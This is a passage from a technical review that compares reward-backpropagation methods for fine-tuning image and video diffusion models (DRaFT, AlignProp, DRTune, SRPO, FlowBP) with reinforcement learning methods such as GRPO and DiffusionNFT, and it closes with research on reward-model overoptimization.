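| ReFL | 0.343 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.354 |

The scores for lengths 1, 5 and 10 lie within 0.007 of one another, which is too close to rank them without error bars. The drop at 30 and 50 is much larger. With an aesthetic score as the reward, results also got worse beyond $K=10$. Short chains need less compute too. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, a 50-step update with checkpointing takes the equivalent of about 200 forward passes of the network, and a one-step update takes 52.

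Nearly all of those 52 go into generating the picture, and DRaFT-LV (LV stands for low variance) computes extra gradients from each picture. After finishing a picture, it adds fresh noise at the level of the last sampling step, $x_1 = a_1 x_0 + b_1 \epsilon$. It then denoises this copy with one network evaluation, scores the result, and adds the new gradient to the total. Using two copies per picture made learning about twice as fast as with $K=1$, with around 10% more computation.

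Averaging over copies is surprisingly helpful, given how similar they look to the original. A failed experiment may explain why. Clark and colleagues tried to save time by computing the reward gradient once and reusing it for every copy, but training became unstable. They suspect that the gradient at the original is a poor substitute for the gradient at a copy. If so, the reward model's gradient changes a good deal between images that a person could hardly tell apart, and averaging over copies smooths out those changes.

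Training on the gradient from only the last sampling step also changes what the model does at earlier steps. Clark and colleagues generated pictures with the original weights for most of the chain and switched to the tuned weights near the end. The pictures changed substantially only when the tuned weights ran for at least the last 10 to 20 steps. The reverse experiment, which switched the tuned weights off partway, showed that they also matter early in the chain. The same network runs at every step, so an adjustment learned on nearly clean latents also alters its predictions on noisy ones, and the effect builds up over 50 evaluations. This wider effect helped in these experiments, but the one-step gradient doesn't measure it, so the method can't correct it when it doesn't help.

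### A random number of steps

AlignProp draws a new $K$ for every update, uniformly between 0 and 50. Prabhudesai and colleagues adopted this after the model collapsed to a single image under full backpropagation. They reasoned that a fixed short length would favour short-range effects, and they cite a 2017 result by Corentin Tallec and Yann Ollivier that random truncation lengths can remove the bias of truncation.

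AlignProp's formula doesn't remove it, however. Write $g^{(t)}$ for the term that step $t$ contributes to the full gradient. An update includes this term only if $K$ is at least $t$, so on average

$$\mathbb{E}_K[\,g_K\,] = \sum_{t=1}^{50} P(K\ge t)\;g^{(t)} \;\approx\; \sum_{t=1}^{50}\Big(1-\frac{t}{50}\Big)\,g^{(t)}.$$

The weight falls from nearly 1 for the last sampling step to nearly 0 for the first. An unbiased estimate would divide each term by its probability of inclusion, but AlignProp omits this correction. The omission probably helps, because the correction would multiply the rare and already enormous terms from the earliest steps by about 50. AlignProp therefore computes a tapered gradient that gives every step some weight but gives little to the steps whose terms explode.

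In the ablation, with HPSv2 as the reward, random truncation reached an average of 3.30 after 100 epochs, compared with 3.14 for $K=10$ and 2.91 for $K=1$. Human raters preferred AlignProp's pictures to ReFL's for quality in 71% of 500 responses and for agreement with the prompt in 65%. Switching off the tuned weights for ten steps at a time showed that the early steps mainly affected the picture's content and the late steps its fine detail. *Text2Stereo* (Garg, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) later used the same random truncation to train a model that generates left and right views for 3D displays.

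### Can the three results be reconciled?

Xu and colleagues write that training on the last step alone was very unstable and gave bad results, but Clark and colleagues found it close to the best option. Prabhudesai and colleagues found it the weakest of the backpropagation lengths in their ablation.

The conflict between the first two groups seems to come from differences in set-up. ReFL restricted to the last step is the same algorithm as DRaFT-1, which ran for 10,000 updates without trouble, so last-step training is not unstable in itself. Xu and colleagues give no numbers for their failed version, which differed from DRaFT-1 in using another reward model, a 40-step sampler, and half-precision fine-tuning with the reward loss scaled down by a factor of 1,000. The last step also has the smallest $b_t/a_t$ in the chain, which makes its gradients smaller, and very small gradients round badly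 in half precision. Clark and colleagues kept their trainable weights in full precision. Rounding error would therefore fit both reports, though this is a guess.

AlignProp's result is harder to explain. Its reported scores are on a scale about ten times larger than DRaFT's, with untuned Stable Diffusion getting 2.74 in AlignProp's results and 0.270 in DRaFT's. On the DRaFT scale, AlignProp's ablation scores are 0.330 for random truncation, 0.314 for ten steps and 0.291 for one. All three are below the 0.347 that DRaFT-1 reached with a single step. AlignProp's one-step run gained only 0.017 over the untuned model, against 0.077 for DRaFT-1, so it either stopped while its score was still rising or got stuck.

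Training length probably doesn't explain the gap, though an exact comparison isn't possible because Prabhudesai and colleagues count epochs and Clark and colleagues count updates. If random truncation were simply faster at the start and one-step training caught up later, one-step training should also have started slowly for Clark and colleagues. Instead, with the aesthetic reward, truncating the gradient to one step substantially increased the reward gained per generated image. Clipping can't explain the gap either, because it has little effect on DRaFT-1. The learning rate might, since AlignProp's was 0.001, five times DRaFT's in the HPSv2 runs. Clark and colleagues tested only fixed lengths, so their table doesn't show whether random truncation would have beaten 0.350 in their set-up. But the two groups do disagree on whether $K=10$ or $K=1$ is better, and neither paper contains the experiment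 that would settle it.

Wu and colleagues ran the closest thing to a neutral comparison, giving each method two hours on four A100 GPUs, with common settings and seven different rewards. AlignProp came last on all seven, but the test put it at a disadvantage, because a time limit penalizes long backward passes and the common learning rate was a fiftieth of the one used in the AlignProp paper. Among the other methods, the right number of steps seems to depend on what the reward measures, and this explains the disagreement better than any setting does. DRaFT-LV, which trains only on the last step, beat DRaFT-10 on the two human-preference models and the aesthetic score. DRaFT-10 did better on the other four rewards: symmetry, compressibility, removing books, and agreement between picture and prompt as measured by CLIP.

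### Reaching the early steps without the chain

Symmetry is the clearest case, because whether the left half of a picture mirrors the right depends on the layout, which the early steps determine. A method that trains only on late steps acts after the layout is set. But training the early steps through the full chain brings back the high memory use and the exploding gradient. Wu and colleagues call this the depth-efficiency dilemma and designed DRTune to get around it.

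DRTune blocks the gradient at the network's input, which leaves only the direct route back through the chain, with its fixed factor of $1/a_{t-1}$:

$$g_{\text{DRTune}} = \frac{\partial r}{\partial x_0}\sum_{t\in S}\frac{w_t}{a_{t-1}}\;\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)}{\partial\theta}.$$

The steps no longer depend on one another, so $S$ can contain any of them, and the backward pass skips the rest. DRTune picks equally spaced steps from a random starting point, and the main experiments used five out of 50. It also uses ReFL's early exit. Training about a tenth of the steps gave the best results for chains of 20 to 50 steps.

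| Method (two hours, four GPUs) | HPSv2.1 | Aesthetic score | Symmetry error (lower is better) | Confidence that books are present (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT-LV | 39.0 | 9.6 | 0.765 | 0.102 |
| ReFL, last 20 steps | 39.4 | 9.9 | 0.733 | 0.002 |
| DRaFT-10 | 37.6 | 8.3 | 0.725 | 0.005 |
| AlignProp | 34.0 | 6.6 | 0.784 | 0.927 |
| DRTune | 40.6 | 10.4 | 0.055 | 0.0001 |

DRTune was the only method that learned symmetry. It scored about 3% higher than ReFL on HPSv2.1. The aesthetic scores need some caution because the predictor was trained on ratings from 1 to 10, and an average of 10.4 is above that range.

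Blocking the gradient in the same way also helps other methods. When Wu and colleagues added the block to AlignProp, it reached a similar reward in about half as many iterations. They also used DRTune to tune a larger model, SDXL 1.0, with HPSv2.1 as the reward, training three of the 25 sampling steps. Human raters preferred the tuned model to the original in 69% of comparisons on 400 prompts, with the narrowest margin on photographs. They preferred it to the commercial generator Midjourney in 37% of comparisons.

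The price of DRTune is a different bias, because its gradient leaves out the nested terms.

Clark and colleagues tried another way to train the whole chain, based on a reinforcement learning method called deterministic policy gradient. They trained an adapted copy of the reward model to predict the final score from a partly denoised latent. The gradient of this prediction can train any step without passing through the later ones. This worked better than full backpropagation but worse than DRaFT's shorter versions, because the predictions were poor at high noise.

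### SRPO: adding noise to a finished picture

Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, start from ReFL's weak point: the jump from a noisy latent is too inaccurate to score. Their solution, Direct-Align, works backwards from a picture that already exists. The program generates a clean picture $x_0$ without gradients, then mixes in noise $\epsilon$ that it keeps on record:

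$$x_t = a_t x_0 + b_t\,\epsilon.$$

Because the program knows the noise, it could subtract it and recover $x_0$ exactly, at any noise level. But then the network would play no part and there would be nothing to train. So the program lets the network predict a small part $q$ of the noise and removes the rest using the record:

$$\hat{x}_0=\frac{x_t - q\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)-(b_t-q)\,\epsilon}{a_t} = x_0+\frac{q}{a_t}\big(\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\big).$$

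Substituting for $x_t$ gives the second form, which shows why this works. The recovered picture is the original plus the network's error scaled down by $q$. Setting $q=b_t$ would give ReFL's jump. With the small values of $q$ that Shen and colleagues used, the recovered picture had the right coarse structure from a latent only 5% of the way through the chain, and at 25% it was nearly indistinguishable from the original. The reward model therefore always scores something close to a real picture, and the gradient passes through a single network evaluation no matter how early the step is. DRaFT-LV also adds noise to finished pictures, but only at the noise level of the last step.

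Direct-Align repeats this at several noise levels for each picture and adds up the rewards, giving less weight to the late steps. The lower weight is based on an experiment with PickScore as the reward. Shen and colleagues trained one model on the earliest quarter of the noise levels, one on the latest quarter and one on the whole range. For each of 200 prompts, annotators marked which model's picture looked most oversaturated, oversmoothed or lacking in detail. They picked the late-trained model far more often than the other two. Because they compared the models only with each other, the result ranks the intervals but doesn't measure how bad any of them was.

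The full method, Semantic Relative Preference Optimization or SRPO, also changes the reward. Reward models built on CLIP turn the picture into a vector $f(x)$ and the prompt into a vector $C$, and the score is proportional to their inner product. SRPO scores each picture against two versions of its prompt, one with a phrase for a desired quality in front, such as realism, and one with a phrase for an unwanted quality. The reward is the difference:

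$$r_{\text{SRP}}(x) = f(x)^{\top}(C_1 - C_2).$$

A bias that has little to do with the wording raises both scores by about the same amount and mostly cancels. For example, Shen and colleagues report that HPSv2 gives higher scores to images with reddish tones and PickScore to those with purple ones. The final version computes the penalty on a step that adds noise instead of removing it. The network's prediction has the opposite sign in such a step, so gradient ascent pushes the model away from the unwanted quality. The program can also apply the reward and penalty at different noise levels.

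Shen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2.1 as the reward, which took ten minutes on 32 GPUs. Ten trained annotators and three experts then rated pictures for 500 prompts. The table gives the percentage of pictures rated excellent.

| Model | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall | HPSv2.1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, untuned | 8.2 | 9.8 | 5.3 | 0.289 |
| ReFL | 5.5 | 6.6 | 3.1 | 0.298 |
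| DRaFT-LV | 8.3 | 9.7 | 4.7 | 0.296 |
| Direct-Align alone | 5.9 | 8.7 | 3.9 | 0.294 |
| SRPO | 38.9 | 40.5 | 29.4 | 0.289 |

Human raters scored SRPO far above the others, but its HPSv2.1 score did not change. Direct-Align alone, which reaches the early steps but keeps the ordinary reward, did worse than the untuned model on all three human measures. Most of the improvement must therefore come from the relative reward. Training on the early steps still helps, since removing them made pictures less realistic and more prone to oversaturation.

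ReFL may have been a weak baseline here, since it raised the HPSv2.1 score by only 0.009, whereas Wang and colleagues got an increase of 0.091 with the same model and reward. SRPO also depends on the reward model recognizing the added phrase. "Painting", the most frequent style word in the preference dataset, worked best, while "cyberpunk", which is rare there, produced grid-like artifacts.

### Two leaps, or a handful of steps

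Flow-matching models like FLUX take steps of the form $x_{i-1}=x_i-h_i v_i$, where $v_i$ is the velocity the network predicts and $h_i$ is the step size. For these models, LeapAlign keeps the nested part of the gradient that DRTune drops. Liang and colleagues run the normal sampler without gradients, store its latents, and pick two of them at random, $x_k$ and the later $x_j$. They then use one velocity to leap from $x_k$ to an estimate of $x_j$, and another to leap from $x_j$ to an estimate of the finished picture. Because they differentiate only two network evaluations, the gradient can reach any step. It contains at most one Jacobian, which they scale down by a factor between 0 and 1.

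A long, straight leap only estimates the latent it is meant to reach. LeapAlign replaces the estimate's value with that of the stored latent, but the gradient still flows through the estimate. The reward model therefore scores the real image, while LeapAlign applies the resulting gradient to a somewhat different one. Wang and colleagues tracked this mismatch during training and found that, in one episode, a very large mismatch coincided with a collapse of the reward.

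Their own framework, FlowBP, avoids the mismatch by retracing the sampler's actual steps. The finished picture is the starting noise minus the sum of all the small moves, so the program can take most velocities from storage and recompute only a chosen set $A$ with gradients on:

$$x_0 = x_N-\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i v_i, \qquad \frac{\partial x_0}{\partial\theta}\approx-\sum_{i\in A} h_i\,\frac{\partial v_\theta(x_i)}{\partial\theta}.$$

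The recomputed velocities equal the stored ones, so the sum still gives exactly the picture the sampler produced. This version, FlowBP-Sparse, resembles DRTune, but the reward model scores the finished picture instead of a one-jump guess. FlowBP-Bridge adds a single Jacobian between an earlier and a later group of steps. FlowBP-Lagrange keeps LeapAlign's two leaps but computes each from several velocities, which makes the leaps more accurate.

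Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with each method, using HPSv2.1 as the reward. They trained their own variants for 300 updates, with 64 images per update. They used ImageReward as a second check and GenEval to test whether the objects, counts, colours and positions in an image match the prompt.

| Method | HPSv2.1 (training reward) | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.302 | 1.01 | 63.3 |
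| ReFL | 0.393 | 1.39 | 65.9 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.390 | 1.39 | 68.3 |
| DRTune | 0.392 | 1.43 | 66.8 |
| LeapAlign | 0.406 | 1.44 | 67.4 |
| FlowBP-Sparse | 0.408 | 1.47 | 68.2 |
| FlowBP-Bridge | 0.412 | 1.52 | 68.8 |
| FlowBP-Lagrange | 0.413 | 1.49 | 69.9 |

Another line of work changes both the objective and the gradient's path. Adjoint Matching (2024) treats fine-tuning as a stochastic control problem and trains towards a fixed target, the pretrained distribution reweighted to favour high rewards. *Efficient Adjoint Matching for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports similar or better results up to four times faster.

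In the FlowBP comparison, passing the gradient through the early steps helps modestly. DRaFT-LV, which takes its gradient from the last step alone, gets 79% of the largest gain in HPSv2.1. On FLUX.2-Klein, a newer model, ReFL scored slightly higher than LeapAlign and clearly higher than DRTune on HPSv2.1, though lower than all three FlowBP variants. More surprisingly, DRaFT-LV scored higher on GenEval than DRTune, LeapAlign and FlowBP-Sparse, even though placing the right objects in the right positions should depend on the early steps if anything does.

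## How does it compare with reinforcement learning on images and video?

In 2023, DRaFT and AlignProp both outperformed DDPO, then the leading reinforcement learning method for image models, by a wide margin. Those results are now mainly of historical interest, because reinforcement learning for image models has become much faster and many teams now prefer it for reasons largely unrelated to speed.

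### The 2023 comparisons with DDPO

Clark and colleagues compared DRaFT with DDPO on a very simple test, using the names of 45 common animals as prompts and the LAION aesthetic predictor's score out of 10 as the reward. DRaFT maximized this score more than 200 times faster than DDPO, which needed 50,000 scored pictures to reach 7.4. DDPO's developers supplied its figures by correspondence because the implementation behind their published results had a bug. Counting scored pictures doesn't overstate DRaFT's advantage, because DDPO has to compute a gradient at every denoising step. If a backward pass again counts as two forward passes, DDPO needs computation equal to about 200 forward passes of the network per picture, compared with 52 for one-step DRaFT.

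Prabhudesai and colleagues also measured training time. With HPSv2 as the reward, four A100 GPUs and equal batch sizes, AlignProp reached a score of 2.8 in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours. That score was only slightly above the untuned model's 2.74 on the training prompts. After 100 epochs, AlignProp scored 3.32 on new prompts and DDPO scored 2.93, compared with 2.86 for the untuned model. With the aesthetic predictor as the reward and unfamiliar animals as prompts, AlignProp reached 8.71 and DDPO 6.82, compared with 5.64 for the untuned model.

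A higher reward score does not guarantee a better image, and SRPO later did very well with human raters without any gain in HPSv2.1. Prabhudesai and colleagues also asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare pairs of pictures, collecting 500 responses to each question. The workers preferred AlignProp's pictures to DDPO's by 82.4% to 17.6% on image quality and by 63.6% to 36.4% on consistency with the prompt. They preferred AlignProp's pictures to the untuned model's at similar rates, 79.2% on quality and 65.6% on consistency. DDPO's pictures therefore did about as well against AlignProp as untuned ones did, which is consistent with the small rise in DDPO's reward score. The study did not compare AlignProp and DDPO at equal reward.

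In 2024 Prabhudesai, Mendonca and colleagues extended the approach to video with a method called VADER, in *Video Diffusion Alignment via Reward Gradients*. Memory is an even bigger problem for video, because the decoder has to produce many frames. VADER uses LoRA, checkpointing and a truncated backward pass, and it decodes and scores only some of the frames. Its rewards came from existing networks, including image preference models, object detectors and video action classifiers. VADER learned faster, in both scored videos and computing time, than DDPO and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains on preferred and rejected outputs without maximizing a separate reward model's score. This is to be expected because the reward gradient covers more pixels in a longer video, while reinforcement learning still gets one number per video.

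### Why many teams chose GRPO

Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO applied GRPO to flow-matching models in 2025. Flow-GRPO makes the sampler random by adding noise at each step and adjusting the mean to compensate, and it gives every denoising step of a picture the same advantage. To save time, it uses fewer denoising steps in training than in normal use. DanceGRPO is similar but keeps the noise level constant over the steps. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a constant level is less effective for image models but more stable for video.

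Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers that build on Flow-GRPO. Part of its appeal is that it can use almost any reward. It can train on GenEval, which applies fixed rules that have no useful gradient, because GRPO needs only the result. With GenEval as the reward, Flow-GRPO raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (2.5 billion parameters) from 63% to 95%. With a text-recognition program as the reward, it raised the accuracy of text in the model's images from 59% to 92%. Lamba and colleagues note that DanceGRPO was also tested with binary feedback.

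GRPO also makes memory easier to manage. Its gradient is a sum of separate terms, one for each denoising step, so a program can compute one term, discard the activations and go on to the next. GRPO doesn't need a backward pass through the decoder or the reward model, so the reward model can be a very large vision-language model on another machine, or a commercial service that returns only a score. Backpropagation needs the reward model's weights and enough memory for its activations. It can still work with large reward models, as Liang and colleagues showed by training through HPSv3, but they take more memory than they would with GRPO.

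Zheng and colleagues call reward backpropagation highly effective, but they also write that memory and exploding gradients limit it to the nearly clean steps at the end of sampling. That was true of ReFL and of DRaFT's best versions, but DRTune had already extended it to the early steps in 2024.

### Flow-GRPO as a noisy form of backpropagation

In an appendix, Zheng and colleagues show that the update in Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, estimates the gradient that backpropagation would compute. Score-function and pathwise gradients were already known to agree on average. They derive this for a single step of the sampler, which clarifies what each method approximates.

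Any first-order sampler with added noise has steps of the form

$$x' = l\,x_t - m\,v_\theta(x_t,t) + n\,\epsilon,$$

where $x'$ is the next latent, $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise, and the numbers $l$, $m$ and $n$ depend on the sampler but not on the weights. Suppose that $N$ copies of the latent $x_t$ each take this step with different noise $\epsilon_i$, and that the sampler then finishes each picture without adding more noise. Let $R(x')$ be the reward of the picture that results from $x'$. GRPO's advantage is $A_i = (R_i - \bar R)/\sigma_R$, where $\bar R$ is the mean reward and $\sigma_R$ the standard deviation. On the first update from a new batch, before clipping has any effect, the policy gradient is

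$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x'_i\mid x_t).$$

The log-probability has the same Gaussian form as in DDPO, here with the squared distance $\lVert x'_i - l\,x_t + m\,v_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2$ and variance $n^2$. We differentiate it with $x'_i$ held fixed. The expression inside the norm equals $n\,\epsilon_i$ at the current weights, so almost everything cancels:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x'_i\mid x_t) = -\frac{m}{n}\;\epsilon_i^{\top}\,\frac{\partial v_\theta}{\partial\theta}, \qquad G = -\frac{m}{n}\Big[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\,\epsilon_i\Big]^{\top}\frac{\partial v_\theta}{\partial\theta}.$$

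The term in brackets is an average of the noise vectors, weighted by how good the resulting pictures were. If a noise vector led to a good picture, the update trains the network to shift its output in a similar direction.

The next step uses Stein's identity, a fact about Gaussian noise that follows from integration by parts. Writing $\mu = l\,x_t - m\,v_\theta(x_t,t)$ for the mean of the step, it gives

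$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(\mu+n\epsilon)\,\epsilon\big] = n\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla R(\mu+n\epsilon)\big].$$

A straight line shows why this holds. If $R$ has slope $k$ in one dimension, then $R(\mu+n\epsilon)=R(\mu)+kn\epsilon$. Multiplying by $\epsilon$ and averaging leaves $kn$, because $\epsilon$ has mean 0 and variance 1. So correlating the reward with the noise reveals the slope without differentiating anything. Subtracting the mean reward makes almost no difference to the average, since the noise itself averages to zero. Putting the identity into $G$ gives

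$$G \approx -\frac{m}{\sigma_R}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla R(x')\big]^{\top}\frac{\partial v_\theta}{\partial\theta} = \frac{1}{\sigma_R}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta R(x')\big].$$

The last equality follows from the chain rule because, with $x_t$ and $\epsilon$ fixed, $x'$ changes by $-m$ times the change in $v_\theta$. The right-hand side is the pathwise gradient for this one step, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards.

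Stein's identity requires a differentiable $R$, but GRPO doesn't. Suppose the output is a single number, the reward is 1 if that number is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and the step has mean 0 and noise $\epsilon$ with standard deviation 1. The reward's slope is zero at practically every sample, so backpropagation gives a gradient of zero. But the average of $R\,\epsilon$ is 0.35, which correctly indicates that the output should increase. GRPO in effect maximizes a version of the reward smoothed by the sampler's noise, which has a slope even when the reward is a count.

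### Two kinds of error

ReFL and Flow-GRPO both estimate how a change at one step affects the finished image. ReFL replaces all the remaining steps with a single jump, so its gradient is precise but applies to an image the sampler would not have produced. Flow-GRPO runs the remaining steps and scores the actual result, but has to estimate the gradient from a few random perturbations.

This estimate is noisy. With 24 pictures in a group and Stable Diffusion's latents of 16,384 numbers, the weighted average of the noise vectors must lie in the 24-dimensional space they span. By a rough calculation, if $R$ is nearly linear around $x'$, the estimate is typically about 88 degrees from the true gradient, barely better than a random direction. Training still works because the errors are mostly independent and cancel over many prompts, steps and updates.

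Flow-GRPO is noisier than this derivation suggests, because it adds noise at every step and a picture's reward reflects the noise from all of them. Several successors are closer to the branching set-up in the appendix. TreeGRPO, for example, splits the sampling chain at chosen points and compares pictures that share everything up to the split. Liu and colleagues report that TreeGRPO trains 2.4 times faster.

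*Reward Score Matching* extends the comparison to many more methods and finds that local gradient methods and policy-gradient methods have their largest errors at opposite ends of the sampling chain. Local gradient methods like ReFL have low variance but are badly biased at the noisy early steps. Policy-gradient estimates are unbiased but grow noisier towards the clean end, where the sampler adds so little noise that its effect on the reward is hard to separate from the effects of other differences between the images. A version of GRPO redesigned using this analysis, which uses more of its computation where the estimate needs it, reached 97% on GenEval at about a fifth of the estimated training cost of an earlier GRPO variant. The paper also improves the gradient methods by evaluating the reward gradient on clean samples and giving more weight to the early steps.

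Since the errors are so different, it makes sense to combine the two kinds of gradient. Euphonium, one of the methods that Liu and colleagues review, does this for video. It trains with GRPO but adds the gradient of a reward model for partly denoised videos to each sampling step:

$$dx_t = \big[v_\theta(x_t,t)+\kappa\,\nabla_{x_t}R_t(x_t)\big]\,dt + \text{noise},$$

where $R_t$ is that reward model and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the guidance. The reward gradient steers the samples towards better videos, and the policy gradient then trains on them. Training converged 1.66 times faster. The gradient affects which videos the program explores, and the weight update doesn't backpropagate through the chain.

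### DiffusionNFT: training on finished pictures

DiffusionNFT avoids both the policy gradient and the reward gradient. Zheng and colleagues generate a group of pictures with any sampler they like, keep only the finished pictures, and add fresh noise to them as in ordinary pretraining. Each picture gets a weight $\omega$ between 0 and 1, which is above one half if its reward is above the group's average and below one half otherwise. With $v$ for the velocity that ordinary training would teach and $v_{\text{old}}$ for the prediction of the model that made the pictures, the loss is

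$$L = \omega\,\lVert v^{+}-v\rVert^2 + (1-\omega)\,\lVert v^{-}-v\rVert^2,$$

$$v^{+}=(1-\lambda)\,v_{\text{old}}+\lambda\,v_\theta, \qquad v^{-}=(1+\lambda)\,v_{\text{old}}-\lambda\,v_\theta.$$

The second prediction, $v^-$, is a mirror image of the first: when $v_\theta$ moves one way from $v_{\text{old}}$, $v^-$ moves the other way. At the start of an update, when $v_\theta = v_{\text{old}}$, the derivative of the loss with respect to $v_\theta$ is

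$$2\lambda\,(2\omega-1)\,(v_{\text{old}}-v).$$

So the network learns to reproduce a picture with $\omega=1$, learns to avoid one with $\omega=0$, and learns nothing from one with $\omega=\tfrac12$. Without the negative term, which teaches the network what to avoid, the reward collapsed almost immediately.

The method needs no log-probabilities and no noise in the sampler, and it doesn't have to store the sampling steps. In four single-reward tests, it was 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO in elapsed time. On GenEval it reached 98% in about 1,000 iterations, whereas Flow-GRPO took more than 5,000 to reach 95%. The 98% doesn't mean that the pictures are better overall. The model that reached it had a PickScore of 21.92, below the 22.34 of the untuned model with guidance. Training on five rewards in turn gave a better balance, with 94% on GenEval and a PickScore of 23.80.

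Other GRPO successors have made similar progress. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists one method that matches Flow-GRPO on three benchmarks, with reported speedups of 8 to 24 times. Backpropagation's 25-fold and 200-fold advantages over DDPO in 2023 are therefore weak evidence of how it would compare with today's reinforcement learning.

### Recent results on larger models

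Liang and colleagues ran the most direct recent comparison, on FLUX.1-dev. They trained all the methods on the same prompts for the same number of iterations. DanceGRPO and the backpropagation methods used HPSv2.1 as the reward. MixGRPO, a faster GRPO variant that adds noise at only some steps, used HPSv2.1, PickScore and ImageReward together. The table gives scores from three other evaluators, although MixGRPO had trained on one of them, ImageReward.

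| Method | HPSv3 | ImageReward | UnifiedReward, match with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, untuned | 13.50 | 1.05 | 3.451 |
| DanceGRPO | 14.83 | 1.23 | 3.466 |
| MixGRPO | 14.75 | 1.62 | 3.439 |
| ReFL | 15.51 | 1.35 | 3.479 |
| LeapAlign | 15.77 | 1.51 | 3.498 |

Even ReFL, the oldest method in the table, beat DanceGRPO on all three. MixGRPO led only on the evaluator it had trained on. This is good evidence that using the reward's gradient still helps when the reward is differentiable. However, the comparison matched the methods on iterations rather than computing time, and it used only reward models as evaluators, with no human raters.

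In a second experiment, Liang and colleagues trained on GenEval-style prompts, still with HPSv2.1 as the reward. The untuned model scored 65.4% on GenEval. LeapAlign raised this to 74.2%, MixGRPO to 72.3%, and DRTune, the best of the older backpropagation methods, to 71.0%. Flow-GRPO, which used the GenEval check itself as the reward, gained far more, raising a smaller model from 63% to 95%. For this task, being able to train on the GenEval check mattered far more than having a better gradient for HPSv2.1.

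DiffusionNFT and the newest backpropagation methods have not been compared as directly. Zheng and colleagues compared DiffusionNFT with Flow-GRPO, while Wang and colleagues compared FlowBP with other backpropagation methods. Both groups trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium but tested it on different prompts. In Wang and colleagues' version, ReFL raised HPSv2.1 from 0.288 to 0.387 in 250 updates with 64 images each, or 16,000 images in all. DiffusionNFT generates that many in 14 epochs. Its five-reward model finished with a lower HPSv2.1 score than ReFL, 0.331, but a higher PickScore, 23.80 compared with 23.40. PickScore was one of DiffusionNFT's training rewards but not one of ReFL's, so these results don't settle which method is better.

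There is less evidence for video, and it is harder to reconcile. *Video Generation Models* (2026), a survey of post-training, lists PPO, DPO and GRPO as the three representative approaches and leaves out backpropagation. It says PPO-style training is fairly uncommon for video because it is hard to tell from a reward for a whole clip which of the many generation steps deserve the credit. But *Seedance 1.0* (2025) describes how ByteDance trained its video generator in the style of ReFL, directly maximizing a combination of several rewards. In ByteDance's tests, this was more efficient and more effective than DPO, PPO and GRPO, and it improved motion, appearance and agreement with the prompt. ByteDance also used direct maximization to train the network that raises the video's resolution.

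GRPO can be slow on video. *Routing Policy Optimization for Online Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a new reinforcement learning method with Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO on Wan2.2, an open video model with 5 billion parameters, using HPSv3 as the reward. Over the first 50 training steps, Flow-GRPO's reward collapsed before recovering, and DanceGRPO made no lasting gain. Flow-GRPO eventually overtook the new method, at a checkpoint after 40,960 generated videos. HPSv3 is differentiable, but none of the three methods uses its gradient.

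## How fast does direct gradient ascent overoptimize the reward model?

An optimizer that raises a reward model's score quickly also takes less time to reach images that the reward model overrates. The score then keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Many researchers believe that backpropagation reaches this stage faster than reinforcement learning, but they don't always mean the same thing by "faster". They may count training steps or scored images, or measure how far the fine-tuned model's outputs have moved from the pretrained model's.

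The unit affects how we should read the 2023 results. If DRaFT's 200-fold advantage over DDPO holds for scored pictures, DRaFT needed at most 250 of them to reach the aesthetic score that DDPO reached after 50,000. Clark and colleagues used 8,000 pictures in each small-scale run, so nearly all of each run would have taken place above that score. Ugly pictures at the end of a run are therefore weak evidence about which method does more damage at the same score.

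### Overoptimization curves for language models

The most careful measurements come from text. Finding the point where true quality starts to fall requires measuring it repeatedly during training, and human raters are too expensive for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they call the gold model, and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels and then optimized a language model against each proxy. Because the gold model had produced the labels, they used its score as the measure of true quality.

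They measured distance with the KL divergence between the optimized model $\pi_\theta$ and the initial model $\pi_0$, and took its square root:

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y)-\log \pi_0(y)\big], \qquad d=\sqrt{D}.$$

As $d$ grows, the proxy score keeps rising, while the gold score rises, peaks and then falls. Gao and colleagues fitted one formula to PPO, which they ran without a KL penalty, and another to best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the weights alone, draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score:

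$$R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha-\beta d).$$

The initial model has a gold score of zero by definition, and each method and proxy has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Roughly, $\alpha$ determines how fast the answers improve at first and $\beta$ how fast the proxy's errors cancel the improvement. Setting the derivative to zero puts the PPO peak at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, and the whole gain is gone at $e$ times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. With best-of-$n$ the peak is at $\alpha/2\beta$ and the gain disappears at twice that distance, or 4 times the KL divergence. (The PPO formula probably fails very close to zero, where its slope is infinite.)

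Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, then used it to correctly predict the gold scores up to $n=60{,}000$. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so they withstood more optimization. More training data helped too, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Making the language model five times larger hardly changed the distance at which the gold score peaked.

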